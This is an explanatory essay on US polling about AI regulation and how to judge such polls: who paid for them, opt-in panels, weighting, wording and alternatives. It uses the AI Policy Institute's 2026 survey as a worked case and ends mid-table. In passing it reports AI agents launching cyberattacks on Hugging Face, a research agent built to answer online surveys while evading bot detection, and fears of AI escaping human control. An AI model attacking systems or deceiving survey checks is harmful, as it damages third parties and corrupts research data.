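# Public support for government action on AI risks, and how to turn it into law covering both current harms and catastrophic risk

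## Background: what the public is said to want, and from whom

AI regulation is governments' attempt to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since the late 2010s, pollsters have asked people in many countries whether they want it, and large majorities have generally said yes. Politicians, companies and campaigners now cite these polls when they argue about new laws. In July 2026, for instance, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support among Republicans and Democrats for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable.

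The usual argument is that most people want the government to act on AI, so a comprehensive AI law has public support. This is a claim to a *public mandate*, meaning that citizens have authorised a government to act. Votes can support such a claim, as can organised deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly. In the United States, the claim has had to rest mostly on polls, because AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaigns for the November 2026 midterm elections (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

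That argument contains three claims, and any one of them can turn out false.

If the public's support is real, a person who tells a pollster that AI needs rules should hold roughly the same view next month, when another pollster words the question differently, and when the rules would have downsides, such as more expensive products or slower medical discoveries. A proposal that sounds responsible and has no stated downsides can easily get a very large majority, so the size of the majority is weak evidence that the support is real.

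Another claim is that this support carries political weight. Someone can sincerely want AI rules and still vote on rents or the price of petrol. If enough people do, a legislator loses nothing by ignoring the polls on AI. Such support lacks what political scientists call *salience*, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take.

Public support for government action on AI risks does not settle what the law should contain, because a voter can strongly want action without having a view on the details. In September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. CBS News, in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, quoted them as conceding that "reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate" the technology, though not about the need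 to act. But a statute consists almost entirely of decisions about how to regulate. Legislators have to decide which companies it covers, what duties they owe, which agency checks compliance, what the penalty is for failing, and whether a state may go further.

The three-part test helps judge whether someone is entitled to say "the public wants this," not whether a given law would be good. Legislatures pass sensible statutes on subjects about which most voters have no opinion, such as the certification of aircraft parts.

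### The harms a law would cover

People who favour "action on AI risks" may have very different risks in mind. *Current harms* are damage that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of jobs, and injury to children who use chatbots. For example, police departments use facial recognition to look for suspects and to watch groups they consider risky, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) notes that it misidentifies people at rates that vary by gender, age and race. Someone the software wrongly matches to a suspect has a complaint today that doesn't depend on any forecast of what AI will be able to do.

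*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The term is vague, and California's legislature had to define it in Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that the law sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or more than one billion dollars in damage. Brookings lists as possible examples a model that someone uses to design a novel biological weapon, large attacks on power grids or financial systems, and a model that carries out harmful actions at scale with no meaningful human oversight.

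The statute's threshold of more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage is lower than the word "catastrophe" might suggest. A very bad train crash can kill fifty people, and a cyberattack on a payment system could cause over a billion dollars in damage without killing anyone. Polls have sometimes asked about human extinction instead. The statute covers far more events than extinction, so support for acting on one should not be taken as support for acting on the other.

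California's law applies to makers of *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a court to apply, lawmakers instead use the amount of computation that went into training the model, the size of the developer, or both. California uses both. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The corresponding computation threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so some models exceed it but fall below California's.

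A *governance framework* is the whole set of laws, agencies, duties and enforcement powers by which a government oversees AI. It may consist of one statute or many. When advocates call a proposed framework "comprehensive", the natural reading is that it covers both current harms and catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 is not comprehensive in this sense, because it deals with the most powerful models and leaves harms such as the misidentification of suspects to other laws. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it covers a broad range of high-risk uses as well as the largest models.

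### Who appeals to the public, and for what

A majority for "action" is useful to nearly everyone in this debate, because it doesn't specify the action.

Legislators who want a federal law are the most obvious users, though they argue from events at least as much as from polls. On 16 September 2026 ten members of the House, from both parties, wrote to their leaders after agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called such incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The passages quoted in the release do not mention public opinion. They treat harm that had already happened as evidence of something worse to come, which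 shows that the two categories of risk overlap in practice. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers in the same week were more willing than before to regulate AI, but that a quick result was unlikely.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would set national safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises both protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" for developers.

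That second aim matters to AI companies. Anthropic endorsed California's law, whose requirements largely matched what the company was already doing. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, but Brookings reports that they stressed the need for *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, so that they would not face different rules in every state. A company that wants preemption can sincerely quote a poll in favour of regulation, because it reads the result as support for a single set of national rules.

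Groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI read the same support as a request for stronger rules, and some of them pay for the polling. Fathom (2025), an organisation that advocates for AI governance, published its own survey findings under the heading "Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action". The organisation that chose the questions also wanted a particular answer, which matters to anyone using its figures, though this is not improper and an advocacy group may well ask better questions than a newspaper. Another such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

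Labour unions and consumer advocates had fought an earlier version of the same project. In June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the reaction as a revolt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a different complaint, from a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Within two days of its release, the bill had been criticised for restricting state laws and for doing too little at the federal level, and both groups of critics could fairly claim that most Americans want AI regulated.

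Opponents of heavy regulation don't have to dispute the polls. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that there are core concerns for a law to address and argues for a light-touch law that would not sacrifice innovation. Such a law would also be "government action on AI". If Cato, OpenAI and the unions can all accept that government should act, a poll showing that most people agree cannot help anyone choose between their positions.

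### The position in December 2026

Polling showed strong support for government action, but the United States had no general federal AI statute. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterms was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs. After the midterms, Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think a federal standard is possible, though they expect the patchwork of state laws to survive. Londono points out that the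 president, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and California already has a statute on frontier models. New York's legislature passed a comparable bill in June 2025, and Illinois's did so in 2026, shortly before the draft Great American AI Act appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding failed.

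### A short history of AI opinion polling

The early figures below predate ChatGPT, so quoting them as current opinion would be misleading. They still matter because the field's habits, including the use of one very influential question, date from this period.

In 2017 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular polling programme, asked people how far they agreed that "robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management". In May 2018 researchers at Brookings polled 1,535 adult internet users in the United States and asked, among other things, whether the government should regulate AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed a broader study for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They registered their analysis in advance, and the firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. They published the results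 in 2019.

Zhang and Dafoe reused the Eurobarometer item to compare Americans with Europeans, as the Center explains in *General attitudes toward AI*. They randomly varied whether the statement concerned AI, robots or both. Overall, 82% of respondents agreed that the technology should be carefully managed, close to the European figure. Opinion was much more divided on whether to develop AI at all, with 41% in support and 22% opposed. Support was 57% among college graduates but only 29% among people with a high-school education or less.

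The survey also listed thirteen problems that AI might cause and asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each. Respondents rated all thirteen as important, so those ratings don't help a legislator decide which to address first. When the researchers combined importance with likelihood, the highest-ranked problems were surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and data privacy. When asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, 12% of respondents expected the result to be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction, and 5% expected it to be extremely good.

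The 82% became the best-known number from the study, but the statement about "careful management" did not specify who should manage AI. A respondent who trusts companies to police themselves can agree with it, and so can one who wants a licensing agency. Government was not the obvious choice in 2018. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49% had it in the military, but federal and state governments ranked below every technology company except Facebook, which came last. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a scholarly paper from the same survey, adds that people's trust in these bodies did not predict whether they supported developing AI. The researchers called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and expected the public to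 become more influential in AI policy over time. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) also argues that the public is a major stakeholder in the technology and ought to have a voice in policy.

About five years after the first survey, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues asked people in Europe and the United States whether they agreed that AI needs careful management. Across the two regions 91% agreed. American agreement had risen by 8% since 2018, and more people on both continents said that they "totally" agreed. Repeating a question with near-unanimous agreement could reveal little more, and other researchers had begun to ask about more specific commitments. Bullock and colleagues used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development, which they class as soft regulation, and banning advanced AI outright, which they class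 as strong. Both measures had broad support. People who trusted the government were more likely to favour them, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Trust had not predicted support for developing AI in 2018, but the 2023 survey asked about restricting it, and perhaps people find it easier on that question to connect their view of the technology with their view of who would be in charge.

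By January 2025 there were so many surveys that keeping track of them took dedicated work. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and introduced AI SHARE, a database of AI opinion surveys built by researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere.

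## Checking how a poll was made and worded

Most people first see a poll as a single percentage in a press release. To judge how far to trust it, a reader needs to know who paid for the poll, who answered it, how the pollster weighted the answers, exactly what the questions asked, which alternatives they offered, and how the pollster handled people who weren't sure. It makes sense to check in that order, because a poll that reached the wrong people is unreliable even if its questions were carefully worded.

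The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a good poll to practise on. The institute (AIPI), an American group that wants stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It reported that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. It also published the wording of all 35 questions and each subgroup's answers, so outsiders can check its claims against the data. The main finding holds up fairly well, but several related claims don't.

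### Who paid

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) designed and ran the survey itself, and describes its research as independent. But in a 2024 press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, it said its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI, and complained that the field had no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". A fight over a Californian bill that year showed how much a sponsor's choice of questions can matter.

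Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of very large AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), fielded in July, described the bill's safety tests and liability rules, gave arguments from both sides, and found 59% in support and 20% opposed. In August the polling firm Bold Decision asked about the same bill, using a question printed in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The firm told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected such rules to drive companies and jobs away. It gave no argument in favour, and found 28% in support and 46% opposed.

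The California Chamber of Commerce promoted that result just before the final votes on the bill. The American Prospect reported that the figures reached a Politico newsletter before the Chamber published the full results. The magazine also noted that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which few small startups do. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned its own poll in May and found 77% support. Polled support for the bill therefore ranged from 28% to 77% in about three months, and each of those two figures suited the organisation that paid for the poll.

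In September AIPI used a better method, writing its questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition. That is close to AIPI's July figure, which suggests that the Chamber's wording was the outlier. But support fell to 54%, with 28% opposed, when respondents weighed fuller arguments, and to 48%, with 33% opposed, when they heard which well-known people and organisations were on each side.

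### Who answered

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a survey of this type from the same week as AIPI's. Pollsters drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file, interviewed 745 by telephone, and texted the other 257 an invitation to answer online. Other pollsters, such as AP-NORC, recruit a standing panel at random and survey its members repeatedly.

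AIPI bought access, through a supplier called Cint Exchange, to *opt-in panels*, which are pools of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. Anyone can join, and some who do are careless or dishonest. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that volunteers are rewarded for each survey, so they have an incentive to take as many as possible. Some of the answers Pew collected to open questions were keyboard-mashing gibberish, and others contained phrases such as "As an AI". An earlier Pew study found that 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

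A small share of bogus answers can badly distort findings about rare opinions while barely changing findings about common ones. Suppose that 7% of a sample agrees with everything. An opinion that 3% of people really hold will then appear to have almost 10% support, and one that 80% hold will appear to have 81%. This is why the best-known failures involve rare beliefs. Undark (2024) describes an opt-in poll that greatly overstated how many young Americans think the Holocaust is a myth, where Pew's more rigorous survey found 3%. Respondents who answer at random instead pull every result towards an even split. If 7% of AIPI's sample had picked among three answers at random, a true result of 78% to 8% would have come out as about 75% to 10%. Bogus answers alone are therefore unlikely to have created AIPI's large majorities, though they could make up a good part of its smallest minorities.

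Automated answers could be harder to spot. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent, plausible survey answers and evaded the usual means of detection. His paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. There is also a financial motive to automate answers. Pew Research Center calculated that five bot accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would bring in $30,000 a month.

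AI agents can fool a survey, but that doesn't show how many are doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that contamination is substantial but argue that Westwood overstates his case and conflates separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply, and two of the five researchers have had ties to Prolific, a company that supplies online survey participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a related analysis, whose researchers also included Prolific employees, which found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating surveys on any significant scale. Natalia Pinzón, a specialist who was not involved, called the work rigorous but thought that coordinated human fraud was the broader problem. For someone reading a poll, it makes little difference whether false answers come from a bot or from a person using many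 accounts.

AIPI included attention checks in its survey and gave less weight to respondents who failed, but did not remove them. Emerson College Polling's *Governor Race 2026* also used respondents from Cint but went further and matched them to a voter file by name and ZIP code. Pew Research Center (2026) tested voter-file matching as a way to remove bogus cases and, as the study's title suggests, did not find an easy fix.

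Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for a firm that sells both random and opt-in samples, so they have an interest in the answer, but their point deserves attention because if most of the people a pollster selects don't reply, those who do are partly volunteers too. Random selection still prevents one person from signing up many times. Pew Research Center's panel members have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average. For its June survey, Pew sent invitations to its own panelists and used no "routers", the software that passes people from one survey to the next.

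That June survey also offers a rough check on AIPI's results. Pew Research Center found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally both. Two weeks earlier, AIPI found 56% concerned, 18% excited and 19% neutral. The populations and answer options differ, which may account for much of the gap in excitement, but both polls put the share who are mainly worried at about half.

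### How the pollster weighted the answers

Few samples match the population, so pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the results down by group, include the number of respondents before weighting. Only 55 respondents were Hispanic, about 5% of the sample, and the institute counted each roughly twice to raise their share to 11%. It had 185 Black respondents, about 18%, and gave each a weight of roughly 0.6 to lower their share to 11%. Around 180 people had not voted in 2024 or weren't sure whether they had, and they made up 5% of the sample after weighting.

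Weighting corrects the balance but makes the results noisier, because a few people's answers now count for a lot. The margin of error reveals how much noisier. For a simple random sample of 1,007 people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

AIPI reports 4.2 points. The ratio of the two margins, squared, is the *design effect*, the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey inflate the variance:

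(4.2 ÷ 3.09)² ≈ 1.85.

Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an *effective sample size* of about 545, so AIPI's poll is at best as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

A design effect of 1.85 is not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.68 for a probability panel of 1,330 adults. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) gives the spread of its weights, so its design effect can be estimated directly. When weights average one, their contribution to the design effect is approximately one plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov's standard deviation was 0.913, which gives a design effect of about 1.83 and, with 1,116 respondents, matches its published margin of four points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll by another group that campaigns on AI risk, had 1,004 respondents and a margin of 4.7 points, which implies a design effect of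 2.3 and an effective sample of about 435. AIPI's June 2024 poll had more respondents, 1,481, but its margin of 5.0 points implies an effective sample of only about 385.

A suspiciously small margin of error is more worrying than a large one. The Chamber of Commerce poll had 1,005 respondents and a stated margin of 3.09 points, which is exactly what the standard formula gives for a simple random sample of that size. It therefore doesn't include any adjustment for weighting.

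Even a properly adjusted margin of error can understate the uncertainty in an opt-in sample. The formula describes how much results would vary if a pollster repeatedly drew random samples, but AIPI's respondents weren't drawn at random. If people who take online surveys for money feel differently about AI from other people of the same age, sex, race, education and voting history, the weights won't correct the difference and the margin won't include it. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) surveyed 3,969 people in eight states, which cut the margin to 2.1 points, but any bias in the panels would have remained. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". It's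 best to treat the 4.2-point margin as the minimum uncertainty.

In 2023, AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were similar. AIPI offers this as evidence that its panels are sound, but YouGov also relies on opt-in respondents, so the two could share a bias.

Results for subgroups are even less certain. The margin of error for 55 Hispanic respondents is about 13 points before accounting for weighting. A gap between AIPI's 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans must be roughly seven to ten points, depending on the question, to clearly exceed chance. AIPI describes partisan differences on its main safety items as "negligible", and the observed gaps of two to six points are compatible with that, but also with real differences of ten points.

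### What exactly the questions asked

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording and overall result of each question, does not support AIPI's claim that most of its policy questions are forced choices that set each option against its strongest objection.

| What respondents judged | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure | Argument against oversight in the question |
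|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | None |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | Need to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review, as for drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | Red tape, slower innovation |
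| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% | Red tape, slower innovation, official control over products |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | Companies understand the technology best |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | Government influence over companies, slower development |

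The 78% comes from a question that gives no argument against guardrails. Its guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while its "no regulation" option puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users. On the questions that do state an objection, a solid majority still supports guardrails, from 59% to 71%, and that range is a better summary of the poll than 78%.

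The table also shows more support for a bill that would *require* testing (71%) than for the testing that government experts were already doing with companies' cooperation (59%). This is odd, because few people would want the stronger measure but reject the weaker one on its merits. Perhaps some Democrats, only 56% of whom supported the existing programme, were reacting to the administration that ran it. The twelve-point gap between such similar proposals suggests how much a question's framing can affect the answers.

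AIPI also writes that it used "split-sample experiments", in which a pollster gives different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample. In the crosstabs, however, 1,005 to 1,007 people answered each policy question, so each respondent saw all eight versions. This is weaker evidence than putting each version to a separate group, because someone who has already endorsed safety reviews several times may want to stay consistent. If respondents saw the questions in the printed order, they had also read twice about bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and once about a "serious risk of losing control", before they reached the choice that gave 78%.

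The largest figures in the poll come from three statements about human control. In total, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 84% that losing control is a serious risk which Congress should address, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The statement about Congress joins two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but worth a hearing cannot answer accurately. The off-switch statement leaves out what the switch would be. AIPI's own report lists possibilities ranging from licensing computer chips to cutting a data centre's power, and people could easily want one and object to another.

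All three also invite *acquiescence bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content because they are polite, in a hurry or have no view. SSRS, a survey firm, finds a similar "positivity bias" among bogus respondents in opt-in samples, which adds to the problem.

Two polls about state AI laws suggest how much wording can affect results. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which an association of technology executives commissioned, found 68% agreeing that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to set national security standards for AI and should not do so. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". If those figures described the same population at the same time, at least 49% would have to agree with both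 statements. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but half the electorate probably hasn't worked out a position that reconciles them.

On a simple model, acquiescence adds only a few points to AIPI's off-switch figure and can't account for the majority. Suppose a fraction *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and these people are otherwise typical. If *t* is the share who would agree on the merits, the pollster observes *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*. With an observed 86%, *t* is about 84% if *a* is 10%, and above 82% even if *a* is 20%. To measure the effect properly, AIPI would have had to give half the sample a statement pointing the other way, and it didn't. It probably matters more that the statements mentioned no downsides.

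### What else respondents could choose

A *forced-choice question*, which makes people pick between stated alternatives, avoids acquiescence because there is no statement to agree with. The result then depends heavily on the alternative. AIPI asked people to compare three policies for advanced AI, two at a time:

- mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%;
- mandatory standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%;
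- a ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The "ban" was closer to a pause, because it would make building more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe.

These results are consistent. Standards beat a ban and a ban beat no regulation, so standards should also beat no regulation, and they did, by the widest margin of the three. Majority preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when every individual is consistent. A circle would have been quite possible if the public had no real views and simply reacted to each question. The ordering is good evidence that most respondents understood the options and wanted rules that stop short of a ban.

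A campaigner could misuse AIPI's poll by truthfully reporting that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, without mentioning that the alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was standards, only 21% chose the ban, so at least 42% of the sample backed it in the first pairing but not in the second. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also reports 63% support for a ban, on smarter-than-human AI, in a 2023 survey. Respondents to that survey rated the proposal without a milder one to compare it with. AIPI's pairings are a reason to doubt that such a figure measures how many people would choose a ban over other rules.

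The weakness of "no regulation" as an alternative matters just as much. Only 8% chose it. Policies that people in the debate defend did about three times as well, with 20% choosing light-touch oversight, 22% voluntary review, and 24% company-led standards. These still lost badly, which is a more impressive result for supporters of oversight than the 78%.

AIPI repeated the exercise with data centres. When respondents chose between allowing local data centres with no AI-specific rules and not allowing them, 57% chose not to allow them and 21% chose to allow them. When the permitted data centres came with AI guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. So a net 19% of the sample abandoned the ban because the alternative had improved. It isn't clear which guardrails persuaded them, since the list included safety requirements, transparency and "job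 protections such as worker retraining", and a respondent who cared only about jobs would also have switched.

The AI Policy Institute overstated its poll results in the press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). It claimed "majority support" for data centres with guardrails, but only 47% supported them. If the sample behaved like a random one, the nine-point lead would have a margin of error of nearly eight points. The institute also reported that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a regulated data centre, but the only other option in that question was an unregulated one, so respondents could not refuse a data centre altogether. When they could refuse, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%.

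Polls on competition with China are just as sensitive to wording. In December 2025 Fox News found that 80% of voters favoured a careful approach to AI that managed its risks, while 20% favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% chose limited regulation as the greater risk, while 33% chose strict regulation. Almost nobody opposes being careful, but "strict government regulations" are easier to oppose. The later poll also recorded 23% as not sure.

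### What happened to "not sure"

AIPI let respondents answer "not sure" and reported how many did, usually between 12% and 20%. This is good practice, since people with no opinion should be able to say so. TechNet's poll, which Morning Consult conducted among 1,978 registered voters, did the same for most questions but not for its headline question. That question required respondents to choose between a single national policy on AI development and "50 individual states" each mandating its own. The result was 71% to 29%.

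In the same poll, 19% answered "don't know/no opinion" to a closely related question about whether a single national standard was important. If a similar share had given that answer to the headline question, drawn proportionally from both sides, the 71% would have been about 58%. The headline question also left out the option of having both federal and state rules, which 73% of voters wanted, according to Common Sense Media.

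TechNet then showed respondents a series of statements, nearly all of them reasons to prefer one national standard, and asked the headline question again "after learning more". Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. The small increase suggests that the two answer options influenced the result far more than the arguments did. TechNet (2025) led its press release with the 75% and did not mention the 71%. The release also said voters thought states should not set "security standards", a much broader category than the poll's "national security standards". Its two-point margin of error does not allow for a design effect, although the sample was weighted on many characteristics.

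TechNet deserves credit for publishing its questions, which lets readers check the wording. In their most quotable questions, both TechNet and AIPI made their preferred policy sound sensible and offered an unattractive alternative. AIPI also asked harder versions, and its policy won those too. TechNet's poll contains no comparable test.

### Criticism of surveys as a method

Some researchers doubt that better questionnaires would be enough. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that used surveys of the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the word "representative" inconsistently, and 38 had no feedback from participants when designing the questions. Tahaei and colleagues warn that a sample can match the population overall and still misdescribe a minority. They cite British health research in which the smoking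 rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one survey and 6% in another, with no such discrepancy for the majority group.

They also place surveys on the "ladder" of citizen participation that the planner Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969. Attitude surveys belong on the fourth of its eight rungs, "consultation," where officials hear from citizens but citizens have no say in what happens next. Tahaei and colleagues would like affected communities to help write the questions. That wouldn't suit a two-day national poll, but who writes the questions matters for any claim to a public mandate. AIPI's respondents could only choose among options that AIPI had written.

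Combining many polls doesn't remove these weaknesses, because the polls can share them. In April 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen gathered a long list of surveys in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), which opens with the claim that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Most of the polls asked about something else, such as whether companies should test their products or whether AI should develop more slowly. In one, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advancement. The list is strong evidence that Americans want rules, but weak evidence that they want the technology stopped.

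### A checklist

| Check | What to look for | What failure looks like in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The client, its goals, and whether an opponent helped to write the questions | A striking result with no link to the wording |
| Who answered | Random selection or volunteers, and adults or voters | "Americans want…", when the sample was registered voters on a web panel |
| Weighting | Raw counts for each group, and a margin larger than 98 ÷ √*n* points, where *n* is the number of respondents | A margin that equals the textbook figure, or a claim about a group of 55 people |
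| Wording | The full question, any arguments in it, and the questions before it | A paraphrase broader than the question, or the higher of two results without the lower |
| Alternatives | Whether anyone in the debate defends the losing option | "63% back a ban", when the only other choice was no rules at all |
| "Not sure" | Whether respondents could say so, and how many did | Two figures that add up to exactly 100%, or 47% described as a majority |
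| Arithmetic | Whether the figures fit the question they are said to come from | 80% for one option and 24% for another in a single forced choice, as in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 release |

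## Measuring how many people want action, and at what cost

Several recent polls pass most of those checks. They come mainly from universities and news organisations that aren't campaigning for a particular AI law, and most used random samples. They suggest that between two-thirds and three-quarters of American adults want more AI regulation, and that about one in ten want less. A majority still supports more regulation when told that safety rules would slow AI development, but support falls a great deal when people are told that the United States might fall behind another country. The main polls haven't tested support against drawbacks that people would notice in their own lives, such as a longer wait for new medical treatments.

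### The size of the majority

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a panel of adults what they thought of the government's record on regulating AI. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports results from February and March 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second round from June and July. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, reports an October survey by the University of Southern California (USC) that included much the same question and was made for a podcast about data centres.

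Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll measured support for stricter rules (described in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). Fox News asked voters in May how urgent the matter was, and AP-NORC asked adults in September about the pace of AI development (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow, 2026).

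| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Result | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Whether government regulation of AI so far has been "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much | 77% / 53% too little |
| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent | – |
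| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults, mostly the same people | As in the spring | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much | 80% / 58% too little |
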